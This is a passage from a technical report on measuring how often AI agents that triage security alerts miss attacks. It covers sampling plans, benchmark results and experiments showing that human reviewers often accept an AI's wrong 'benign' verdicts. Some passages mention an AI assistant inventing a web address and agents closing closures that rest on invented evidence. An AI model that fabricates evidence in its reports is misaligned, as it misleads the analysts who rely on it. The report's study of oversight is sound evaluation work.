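Class A has the strictest quality limit. An incident with several errors is counted under the worst one, so a dangerous error still counts as dangerous when the same incident has many harmless ones. The company's software picks cases at random every week but samples critical cases far more often, so an overall error rate calculated from the sample would need reweighting. Bortoluzzi gives no sample sizes or results.

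InfoGuard checks more when quality falls and less when it stays high. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an older American standard of the same kind, has exact rules for this. Inspection tightens as soon as two batches fail within a run of five, and returns to normal after five in a row pass. It can relax after ten batches pass with few defects, provided production is steady, but a single failure ends the relaxed inspection.

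Finding no errors in a sample of 20 from a day's 500 alerts rules out only error rates above about 14%, or 70 wrong decisions a day. Expel's rule allows some defects in a passing sample, so a pass rules out even less. The rule itself is also in some doubt, because the standard's limit is a percentage, and at 4% the American tables allow two defects in a sample of 20 rather than four. The table gives the chance that a day's work passes under each reading.

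| True share of alerts with a defect | Passes if four defects are allowed | Passes if two are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 92% |
| 10% | 96% | 68% |
| 20% | 63% | 21% |
| 30% | 24% | 4% |

One day's sample can therefore detect only very poor work, but the checks become more informative as they accumulate. Twenty checks a day for a year add up to 7,300. If all of them found no errors, they would rule out an error rate above about 1 in 2,400, provided that nothing important changed during the year.

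Even the switching rules are too slow for missed attacks. Suppose the triage system in the running example broke down and closed every alert, so that 1 closed alert in 1,000 was an attack. A SOC that checked 20 closed alerts a day and failed any batch containing a missed attack would wait about 700 days on average for the two failures that trigger tighter inspection. Stricter limits do not solve the problem. The American tables go down to a limit of 0.01%, for which they prescribe 1,250 checks with no defects, but by the rule of three a clean sample of that size rules out only rates above 0.24%. The limit is the defect rate that should usually pass inspection. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) has plans for single batches that start instead from the worst rate that could slip through.

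Acceptance sampling suits errors that are common enough to appear in small samples, such as unclear justifications and skipped steps. It works better on escalated incidents, where attacks are less rare, than on closed alerts. A SOC that used it to look for missed attacks would pass nearly every inspection whether or not its triage worked.

### Errors in the reference answers

All the calculations for random samples assume that a reviewer who opens a closed alert will recognise any attack in it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers that finding no side effects means little unless the search was thorough. *SIR-Bench* gives a range for tier-2 analysts that starts at 85% of attacks recognised. At that rate, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.85n), and the SOC needs about 35,000 reviews instead of 30,000. But attacks that the system missed may also be hard for people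 to recognise. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the SOC needs 60,000 reviews.

Reviewers' false alarms do even more damage. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which asks how to confirm that a parasitic disease has nearly disappeared, gives the expected number of positive results from N tests as

N × [a + (b − a)p]

For alert reviews, a is the share of harmless alerts that the reviewer wrongly calls attacks, b is the share of attacks that the reviewer recognises, and p is the closed-alert error rate. With 30,000 reviews, a at 0.1% and b at 85%, reviewers would report about 30 attacks if there were none, and about 32.5 if 1 closed alert in 10,000 was an attack. Chance alone moves the count by about 11 either way, so the SOC could not tell these cases apart. It has to investigate every reported miss further, for instance by calling the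 computer's owner, until almost no false reports remain.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), a SOC expert marked which earlier events mattered for understanding an alert, and a second expert from the same SOC repeated 11% of the work. Their answers were identical in about 40% of the repeated cases and very different in about 20%. Judging which events matter is harder than deciding whether an alert is an attack, so these figures probably overstate disagreement over verdicts. A SOC can measure its own disagreement rate by giving some alerts to two reviewers who work separately.

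A more serious problem arises when the reviewer has already seen the AI's verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a working SOC in which analysts closed tickets with an AI assistant's draft in front of them. Analysts and assistant disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the assistant had labelled the activity malicious and the analyst had labelled it benign. In one case, a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports the computer's internet address. The alert's background notes linked to a malicious program that uses the same service, and the assistant confused the service with the program.

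The paper takes the analysts' corrections as a sign that they stayed vigilant. They caught some false alarms, and one noticed a web address that the assistant had invented. But the analysts never marked a ticket malicious when the assistant marked it benign. Either the assistant missed nothing or the analysts accepted its misses, and their verdicts can't show which. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Intezer collects from customers and the agreement rates that vendors advertise have the same weakness.

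Reviews meant for measurement should therefore be blind. The reviewer gets the alert and access to the logs, but not the system's verdict or explanation. The review set should mix closed alerts with escalated and seeded ones, because a reviewer who knows that every alert was closed can guess what the system decided. Reviewers should also look at an alert within days. text/plain notes that expert examination can fail once a threat is inactive, for example because the attacker's server has gone offline. Knowledge that arrives later may still justify a second look.

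### How long a result lasts

Reviews and seeded attacks measure one system at one time. ISO's standard assumes batches from one producer using one production process, and requires separate treatment when either differs. By that logic, a triage agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every month counts as a new process every month. At 20 checks a day, a SOC would complete 600 reviews of each version. If none found an error, the SOC could rule out error rates above 0.5% for that version, but it could not add those reviews to the reviews of earlier versions without assuming that the versions behave alike.

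Averages can hide such a change. Dropzone AI, another triage vendor, tracks precision and the share of attacks caught as rolling averages over several periods. A week after an update, 92% of the results in a 90-day average still predate it. The company also watches for short-term shifts after each release, which is more useful at that point.

A SOC can avoid measuring error rates from scratch for each new version of the system by storing reviewed alerts and seeded attacks, together with the logs that the system consulted. The new version judges the stored cases, and staff review only those where its verdict differs from the old version's. The SOC can also run both versions side by side on live alerts. If the new version closes 9,900 alerts in a day and the old one would have closed all but 60 of them, reviewers can concentrate on those 60. These comparisons show whether the new version is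 worse than the old one, but they cannot reveal misses that both share.

Changes in the data are harder to test by replaying stored alerts. A new cloud service produces alerts that the stored collection does not contain, and a broken log feed can make an unchanged system miss attacks it used to catch. Attackers also change their methods, sometimes because they have learned which alerts the system closes. A SOC should replace old seeded attacks with new ones based on recent incidents, and should treat results from before a major change as evidence about a different environment.

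### A measurement plan for one SOC

Suppose the SOC in the running example, a mid-sized centre with 10,000 alerts a day, can spare one full-time analyst (40 hours a week) for measurement. It could divide that time over a 13-week quarter as follows.

| Activity | Hours a week | Amount in a quarter | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review of random closed alerts | 10 | 780 alerts | Closed-alert error rate below about 1 in 260 |
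| Blind review of risky closed alerts | 13 | 1,014 alerts | Few misses where staff most expect them |
| Seeded attacks | 12 | 312 attacks | Miss rate below about 1% for attacks like these |
| Searching old alerts after each discovery | 5 | Every confirmed attack | A minimum number of real misses |

Counting false alarms takes almost no extra work, since analysts only have to record whether each one was a strict false alarm or a benign trigger.

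The random reviews are too few to measure the miss rate. An error rate of 1 in 260 closed alerts would mean 38 missed attacks a day, more than the SOC believes it faces. The reviews are meant to count more common faults, such as closures that rest on a failed search or on evidence the agent invented. If 5% of closures have such faults, 780 reviews will find about 39, and a rise from one quarter to the next is an early warning that misses may be rising too.

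The risky group should include alerts that the system closed with low confidence, alerts from critical servers, and alerts of types first seen that month. The SOC should also add a few events that its rule exceptions suppressed. It needs to record each alert's chance of selection so that it can reweight the results.

The 312 seeded attacks should cover at least 40 techniques, about ten of them new each quarter. If the system treats all versions of a technique alike, succeeding on all 40 shows only that it fails on no more than about 7% of techniques. The SOC should therefore report both figures, along with the model version it tested. It should report results for new techniques separately, because they are the best available evidence of how the system handles attacks it has not seen.

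An annual red-team exercise and a twice-yearly comparison with a second detector would need their own budget. Before a new model version goes live, the SOC should test it on the stored alerts and seeded attacks, and hold it back if it closes any attack that the old version escalated. When any of these checks finds a missed attack, the analyst should then search for other alerts that the system closed for the same reason.

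## Benchmark tests of AI agents that triage alerts

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers. It avoids the main difficulty of counting misses in a live SOC, which is searching thousands of closed alerts for attacks. It also lets researchers test different agents on the same alerts. The drawback is that the alerts, the attacks and the ratio between them come from somebody else's network or from a simulation.

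### Five ways to organise one model

The most detailed of these tests is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed public logs of a staged four-day intrusion through a SIEM, which raised alerts about both the attack and the routine activity around it. The test uses 1,247 of these alerts, 225 caused by the attack and 1,022 harmless. An agent receives one alert at a time and can search the SIEM for related alerts, events involving a particular user or address, and unusual patterns. It then closes or escalates the alert.

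The researchers gave this task to one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and organised its work in five common ways.

| Method | What the model does | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and answers | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 | 51.6% |
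| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 | 70.2% |

The simplest method did best, wrongly escalating only one harmless alert. It also used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that language models process), at about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and did worst. Self-Consistency, which takes a majority vote across several runs, used 28,000 and missed slightly more attacks than a single ReAct run. A majority vote can't be expected to help when a typical run misses more than half of the attacks.

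### Why the agents closed attack alerts

Tsegai and colleagues went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns behind the misses.

The agents treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When none of ReAct's searches returned any records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, and in this test it was no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five methods, the agents closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 211 of them (18.4%) came from the attack, about the same as the share of attack alerts in the whole test (18.0%).

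This pattern also helps explain why more searching did not improve results. On the 120 attack alerts where both methods retrieved records, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated nearly the same number (85 and 79), but ReAct ended up with no records more often. The alerts without records may have included harder cases, so the empty searches did not necessarily cause the misses.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed its verdict on 95 alerts, correcting 16 errors and making 79 correct verdicts wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification mostly closed alerts that the model had been about to escalate. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new information and only reinterpreted what it already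 had.

The agents also took no more care before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a wrong closure is much less likely to be discovered. They made about as many searches before either decision, and four of the five methods found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

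### AIDA and the source of its gains

The researchers then designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to counter these patterns. It divides the work between four components:

- The Strategist decides what to search for and then commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor is ordinary software that runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or came back empty.
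- The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is reasonably complete.

In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful mail logins to one account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that no login had failed and that all seven came from the same internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

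Using GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms (1.2% of harmless alerts). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks. It made more than twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The debate between the agents does not explain the drop in misses. The Judge reversed the Strategist's verdict 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. These reversals cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but left the Strategist's 7 misses unchanged. A smaller test on 300 of the alerts also supports this conclusion.

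| Agents taking part | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Most of the improvement over Direct-Prompt probably came from the Strategist's instructions, though the Executor's clearer record of search results may have contributed. The instructions describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision. They also state that the text of a scan alert is often the only evidence, so a lack of other evidence does not make the alert harmless. This advice is sensible, but it suits this test unusually well because nearly all the attack alerts came from scans. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

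### One intrusion, mostly scanning

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from an attempt to guess the names of directories on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in the publishing software WordPress. AIDA caught 217 of these 220. It caught only one of the other five, missing all three alerts about scans of network services and one of the two about the attacker gaining administrator rights. The 3.1% miss rate therefore mostly reflects how AIDA handled two kinds of web scan, and five alerts are too few to estimate a rate for the other attacks.

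A much simpler program would have done better. Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a program that escalated every alert from those rules and closed the rest would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have chosen those rules without knowing which alerts were attacks, and on a busy public website harmless visitors trigger such errors all the time. But the pattern means an agent could score well on this test with little understanding of the organisation.

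All 225 alerts also belong to the same intrusion. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so every method detected the intrusion if misses are counted per intrusion rather than per alert.

Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on a second scenario of 337 alerts, 20 of which came from an intrusion that included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised 2 false alarms. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, found nothing but the original alert, and closed the alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed. The result is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as 25%.

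### Errors that the methods share

All five original methods missed the same 26 attack alerts and caught the same 32. If their errors had been independent, about 9 alerts would have been missed by all five and about 4 would have been caught by all five. Some attack alerts were therefore hard for every method, and others were easy.

The five methods still differed enough for a combination to catch more attacks. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would have missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts (11.6%), far fewer than the best single method. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of 14%. In the running example, that rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day instead of 100.

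AIDA caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that the other methods missed, so most of them contained enough evidence for GPT-4.1 to recognise them as attacks. Some attack alerts may not contain enough evidence. Three of the 225 came from log lines that differed from those of harmless activity only in the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three.

Different models may still make many of the same errors. In AIDA, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, each caught 50 attack alerts, missed four and raised one false alarm on the 300-alert subset. They disagreed on only two alerts, so they shared at least three of their four misses. A SOC that ran both and escalated any alert that either one flagged would have caught at most one more attack alert than with either model alone.

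Other models did much worse in the same design. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but raised 31 false alarms, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B caught 33 with 5 false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 attack alerts. One model's good result in a given design is weak evidence of how well a model the vendor later replaces it with will perform.

### Near-perfect scores on small samples

Results on SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, are much more favourable. The table groups the four models' verdicts on its 135 alerts by the network traffic collection each alert came from.

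| Model | First collection: attacks caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Second collection: attacks caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 18 | 4 | 16 |

GPT-5 was right on 98% of the cases in the first collection and 97% in the second. It is a newer model than GPT-4.1, but it also had an easier task. Each case included a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent did not have to work out where to look, the step at which agents in ALERT-BENCH most often failed. Tsegai and colleagues tested none of the four models in this table, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the task.

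On the second collection, each of the four models caught 4 of the 5 attacks, reported as 80%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy there was 86%, the same as a program would get by closing all 35 alerts unread. GPT-5 raised no false alarms in 80 harmless cases, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. In the running example, that could mean as many as 370 false alarms a day.

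*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an even smaller test, in which a triage agent achieved perfect precision and recall on six invented alerts. Four of the alerts were attacks, and fixed rules caught three of them (75%), one fewer than the agent.

SIABench also has 25 longer investigations of real attacks, in which an agent answers a series of questions about what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of about 82% of the questions in each case correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 cases. One failure often led to others. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious file from the traffic could not answer any later questions about that file.

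### Production alerts and newer models

*CORTEX* used alerts from working SOCs to compare a system that divides each investigation among specialised agents with a single agent that had the same tools. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor. The multi-agent system raised the F1 score on alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and lowered what the paper calls the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. However, it used nearly six times as many tokens and took a median of 152 seconds per alert instead of 45.

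The meaning of the 14.2% rate is unclear. According to the paper, it was calculated on alerts that the system had judged to need no action. Taken literally, that makes it a closed-alert error rate, meaning that about one closed alert in seven should have gone to an analyst. If it is instead an ordinary false-alarm rate, the system would raise about 1,400 false alarms a day in the running example. The results include no separate miss rate. The labels also reflect written criteria, such as two logins more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time, so the test partly measures how well the agents apply the SOC's own rules.

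*LEGION*, by Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) at the vendor Legion Security, tests the newest models but includes no harmless alerts. The team built 74 attack scenarios and inserted them into the logs of simulated companies. Each investigation starts from an alert about an attack, and the agent has to list the internet addresses, web links and email accounts that the attacker used. With GPT-5.5, five agent designs found 82–88% of them, but only 61–72% of the items they listed belonged to the attack. In a smaller comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and two GPT-5.6 models, that share ranged from 40% to 85%. A SOC that automatically blocked everything on such a list would also block many harmless addresses.

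The agents had most trouble with attacks that never produced a sharp anomaly. In invoice fraud spread over several weeks, they reached 38–75% of the conclusions an expert would expect. When a departing employee copied files using a valid account, they reached 52–72%. Extra noise made little difference, and one design's precision fell only from 69% to 67% after the researchers tripled the harmless activity that looked suspicious. But every alert pointed to a real attack, so the agents knew where to start. The task is much harder without such a starting point. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chona and colleagues in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without any hints, and frontier models failed badly.

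### Consistency over repeated runs

A SOC also needs to know whether an agent that judges an alert correctly once would do so again. ALERT-BENCH doesn't measure this, because each method judged each alert only once. SIABench ran its investigations three times with two older models. Scores were fairly stable overall, but GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks, where one wrong command could change the rest of the investigation.

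The fullest study of the question is outside security. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

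The consistency score equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at a task, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. The average over all tasks was low for every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with robustness to small changes in the task and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence into an overall score. This score rose only slightly in two years, and hardly at all on the research tasks, although the models had become much more accurate.

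These models did become more reliable in the sense of "nines", where reliability means a low error rate. The consistency measure doesn't capture this improvement because, by design, it ignores whether a consistent result is right. A model that goes from no successes in five attempts to four is more useful, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36.

The researchers acknowledge that a model that never fails would be consistent automatically, but current models are far from that point, and until they reach it, the distribution of their failures matters. Suppose two triage agents each miss 10% of attack alerts. If one always misses the same kind of attack, a SOC can discover this with seeded attacks and send alerts of that kind to people. If the other misses attacks at random, the SOC can't single out a kind of alert for human review, but running the agent again may catch what it missed the first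 time.

Newer models' average stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a SOC that wants to pass doubtful alerts to people needs the model to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Recent models were generally better at this on the customer-service tasks. On the research tasks there was no clear improvement, and some of the newest models were worse.

### From a benchmark score to a working SOC

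In ALERT-BENCH, 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real attacks. That figure depends on the share of alerts that come from attacks, which is almost one in five in the benchmark and one in 1,000 in the running example. The next table applies the measured error rates of AIDA and Direct-Prompt to the running example.

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the benchmark | 99% | 95% |
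| Attack alerts caught per day | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| Attack alerts missed per day | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| False alarms per day | 10 | 117 |
| Precision in the running example | 38% | 8% |

AIDA's precision falls to about 8%, and at the supercomputing centre's prevalence of roughly one in 10,000 it would be below 1%. AIDA is probably still the better choice. Each additional attack alert it catches comes with about 29 extra false alarms, which would take an analyst about five hours to review at ten minutes each. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, which adds roughly $1,100 a day.

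These projections are rough. Allowing for chance alone, AIDA's 12 false alarms in the benchmark could correspond to anywhere from about 70 to 200 a day in the running example, and Direct-Prompt's single false alarm to anywhere from almost none to more than 50 a day. In addition, three detection rules raised 96% of the harmless alerts in the benchmark, mostly about successful mail logins and encrypted connections. A working SOC has many more kinds of harmless alert, and an agent might handle some of them much worse.

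Even if an agent caught all 225 attack alerts, the rule of three would show only that its miss rate is below about 1.3%. To show that at least half of the agent's escalations would be real attacks in the running example, a benchmark would need about 3,300 harmless alerts, with no false alarms. To show 90% precision at a prevalence of one in 10,000, it would need about 300,000 harmless alerts, again with no false alarms. Running AIDA on that many would cost roughly $33,000, so obtaining that many alerts with trustworthy labels would be harder than paying for the run.

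The accuracy of its labels limits what any benchmark can measure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If 1% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, it can't be used to confirm that an agent's error rate is 0.1%. ALERT-BENCH counts an alert as harmless if it matches no recorded step of the attack. This is reasonable when researchers staged the attack themselves, but in a real SOC nobody has a complete list of the attacker's steps.

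The benchmark also leaves out most of what an analyst knows about the organisation. AIDA could look up which computer had sent an alert, but not what the computer was for, what role a user had or whether somebody had approved the activity. Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting records of this information in future. Many verdicts would depend on these records at the supercomputing centre, where about half of all alerts were benign triggers.

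## Experiments on people who check automated verdicts

Benchmarks test an agent alone, but many SOCs have people check at least some of its verdicts. How much safety this adds depends on how often they notice mistakes. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI in its field. One open question it lists is when reviewers catch AI errors and when they merely approve them. A Microsoft experiment tested this on professional security analysts by planting wrong verdicts.

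### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that judges emails reported by employees as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick the recipient into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants were outside security analysts, about a third of them with more than three years' experience. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not. Bono divided them at random into three groups:

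- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, without any AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation with each email, and the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first.
- 59 saw the emails in that same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To make it look as if the agent had cleared an attack, Bono reversed its verdict and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

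Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack that the agent had apparently cleared and one harmless email that it had apparently flagged. The other 23 verdicts were correct, four on attacks and 19 on harmless emails. Bono told the group with the AI that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the rates in these emails.

The commercial product closes every email that the agent clears, so analysts read only the flagged ones. Bono used the AI group's results on flagged emails to calculate how this arrangement would perform. If the agent made no errors and 12% of emails were attacks, as in the original 93, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the group without AI. If 20% of emails were attacks, the agent caught 80% of them, and 80% of its flags were correct, analysts would find 3.1 times as many.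 In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

| | Without AI | With a perfect agent | With an agent at 80% precision and a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Attacks caught | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The 100% precision follows from the assumptions, because analysts who read only real attacks cannot raise a false alarm. In the last column, the agent closes one attack in five before anybody sees it, and the analysts then miss some of the rest. After adjusting for experience, Bono found that the share of attacks caught was 4 percentage points lower with AI than in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bono concluded that the productivity gains come without a loss of protection, but the trial was too small to show that, since its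 results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 7.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

Although the product hides cleared emails, the analysts in the trial judged all 25. The next table shows how often they were wrong.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with AI | Analysts wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
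| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

The last row matters most for oversight. When the agent had apparently cleared an attack, 26 of the 56 analysts who saw its verdict (46%) missed the attack too, compared with 9 of the 52 without the AI (17%). Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

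A false "malicious" verdict had no significant effect. Analysts with the AI spent 53% more time on each malicious email, and Bono concludes that they did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. However, nearly half of the analysts without AI also mistook the wrongly flagged emails for attacks, and the data don't rule out an effect of more than 20 points.

Part of the rise in misses may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the AI always saw the wrongly cleared attack among the last 20 emails, where the other 19 were harmless, while analysts without it could see the attack at any point. A third group saw the emails in the same order as the AI group but without verdicts. Its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the paper doesn't report it.

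Agreeing with the agent was also partly sensible. Analysts without the AI wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails. If they had judged only the emails the agent cleared, 95% of which were harmless, about eight in nine of their objections would have been mistaken. An analyst who knows that the agent is right 95% of the time has good reason to doubt a vague suspicion, but an analyst who reasons this way is less useful as a check on the 5% the agent gets wrong.

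The evidence is also narrow. All the planted misses came from ten versions of the same 11 malicious emails, and the analysts were new to the agent and used it for less than an hour on average.

### Reliance on AI in other experiments

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

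Other experiments have found smaller effects than Microsoft's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, and members of the public about 18%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. This rate is low partly because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. The AI's advice also led the experts to correct 29 mistakes, so it caused slightly more errors than it fixed on this yes-or-no question.

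Microsoft's results may help explain why analysts in the working SOC studied in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* never overruled the assistant when it called something benign.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association, published an experiment with more favourable results. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 participants investigated two alerts, either by hand or with an AI tool from Dropzone. The first alert concerned a storage area on Amazon's cloud, and the second concerned failed logins to Microsoft's account system. *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), also from the Alliance, reports that 97% of the AI group reached the right conclusion about the first alert, compared with 68% of the manual group. On the second, the figures were 85% and 63%. The AI group was also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

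Dropzone supported the project but had no influence on the content, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2025), although the same press release presents the report as coming from both organisations. The random assignment to groups is a strength. The claim that AI halved the effect of fatigue is weaker, because it rests on how much thoroughness dropped between two different alerts, and the second may have been harder.

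The published list of the study's measures includes no test of wrong AI answers. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* quotes the report as covering alerts where people must "validate a malicious finding". If the tool was right about both alerts, an analyst who copied its answers would have scored 100%. The high accuracy therefore can't show whether analysts used good judgement or deferred to the tool.

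The manual group was wrong about a third of the time but was as confident as the AI group, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review interpreted the equal confidence as evidence against over-reliance, but a SOC should not take a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review was correct.

### Who should check what the agent clears

Bono concludes that people should not read the emails the agent clears, because people mostly agree with the agent and reading takes time. Another possible conclusion is that people should check some of those emails without seeing the verdict. The next table applies the trial's error rates to 100 emails, of which 20 are attacks. At those rates, the agent clears four of the attacks and flags four of the harmless emails.

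| Arrangement | Emails people read | Attacks caught (of 20) | Harmless emails wrongly flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 16 | 29 |
| People read only what the agent flags | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| People read everything and see the verdicts | 100 | 16 | 13 |
| People see the verdicts on flagged emails but not on cleared ones | 100 | 17 | 29 |

Microsoft's arrangement needs only a fifth of the reading that people would do if they also checked the 80 cleared emails. Checking those emails with the verdicts visible catches about two more attacks. Checking them without the verdicts catches about three more, but also flags many more harmless emails. Neither is obviously worth the time as a way to catch more attacks, and the results would be worse in a SOC. If analysts checked all 9,891 closed alerts in the running example at the error rate they had without AI, they would raise about 3,500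 false alarms a day to find one attack.

Checking some cleared emails, like sampling closed alerts, is a way to find out if the agent gets worse. If it cleared every example of a new kind of phishing email, analysts who read only flagged emails would notice nothing except a slightly shorter queue. Microsoft's trial is good evidence against showing people the verdicts on cleared emails and asking them to confirm, but it doesn't show that cleared emails need no checking.

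A compromise is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, which reduced over-reliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool*. But this did not fully protect the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, since the 38 correct answers they dropped were their own initial estimates. A SOC that uses this method should keep the reviewer's first answer even if the reviewer later changes it. Explanations are less dependable than deciding first, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone.

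### The prevalence paradox

Hiding the verdict removes one cause of misses. Another is the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to overlook rare things, such as attacks among closed alerts. In experiments where people search pictures for a target, making the target rarer has raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

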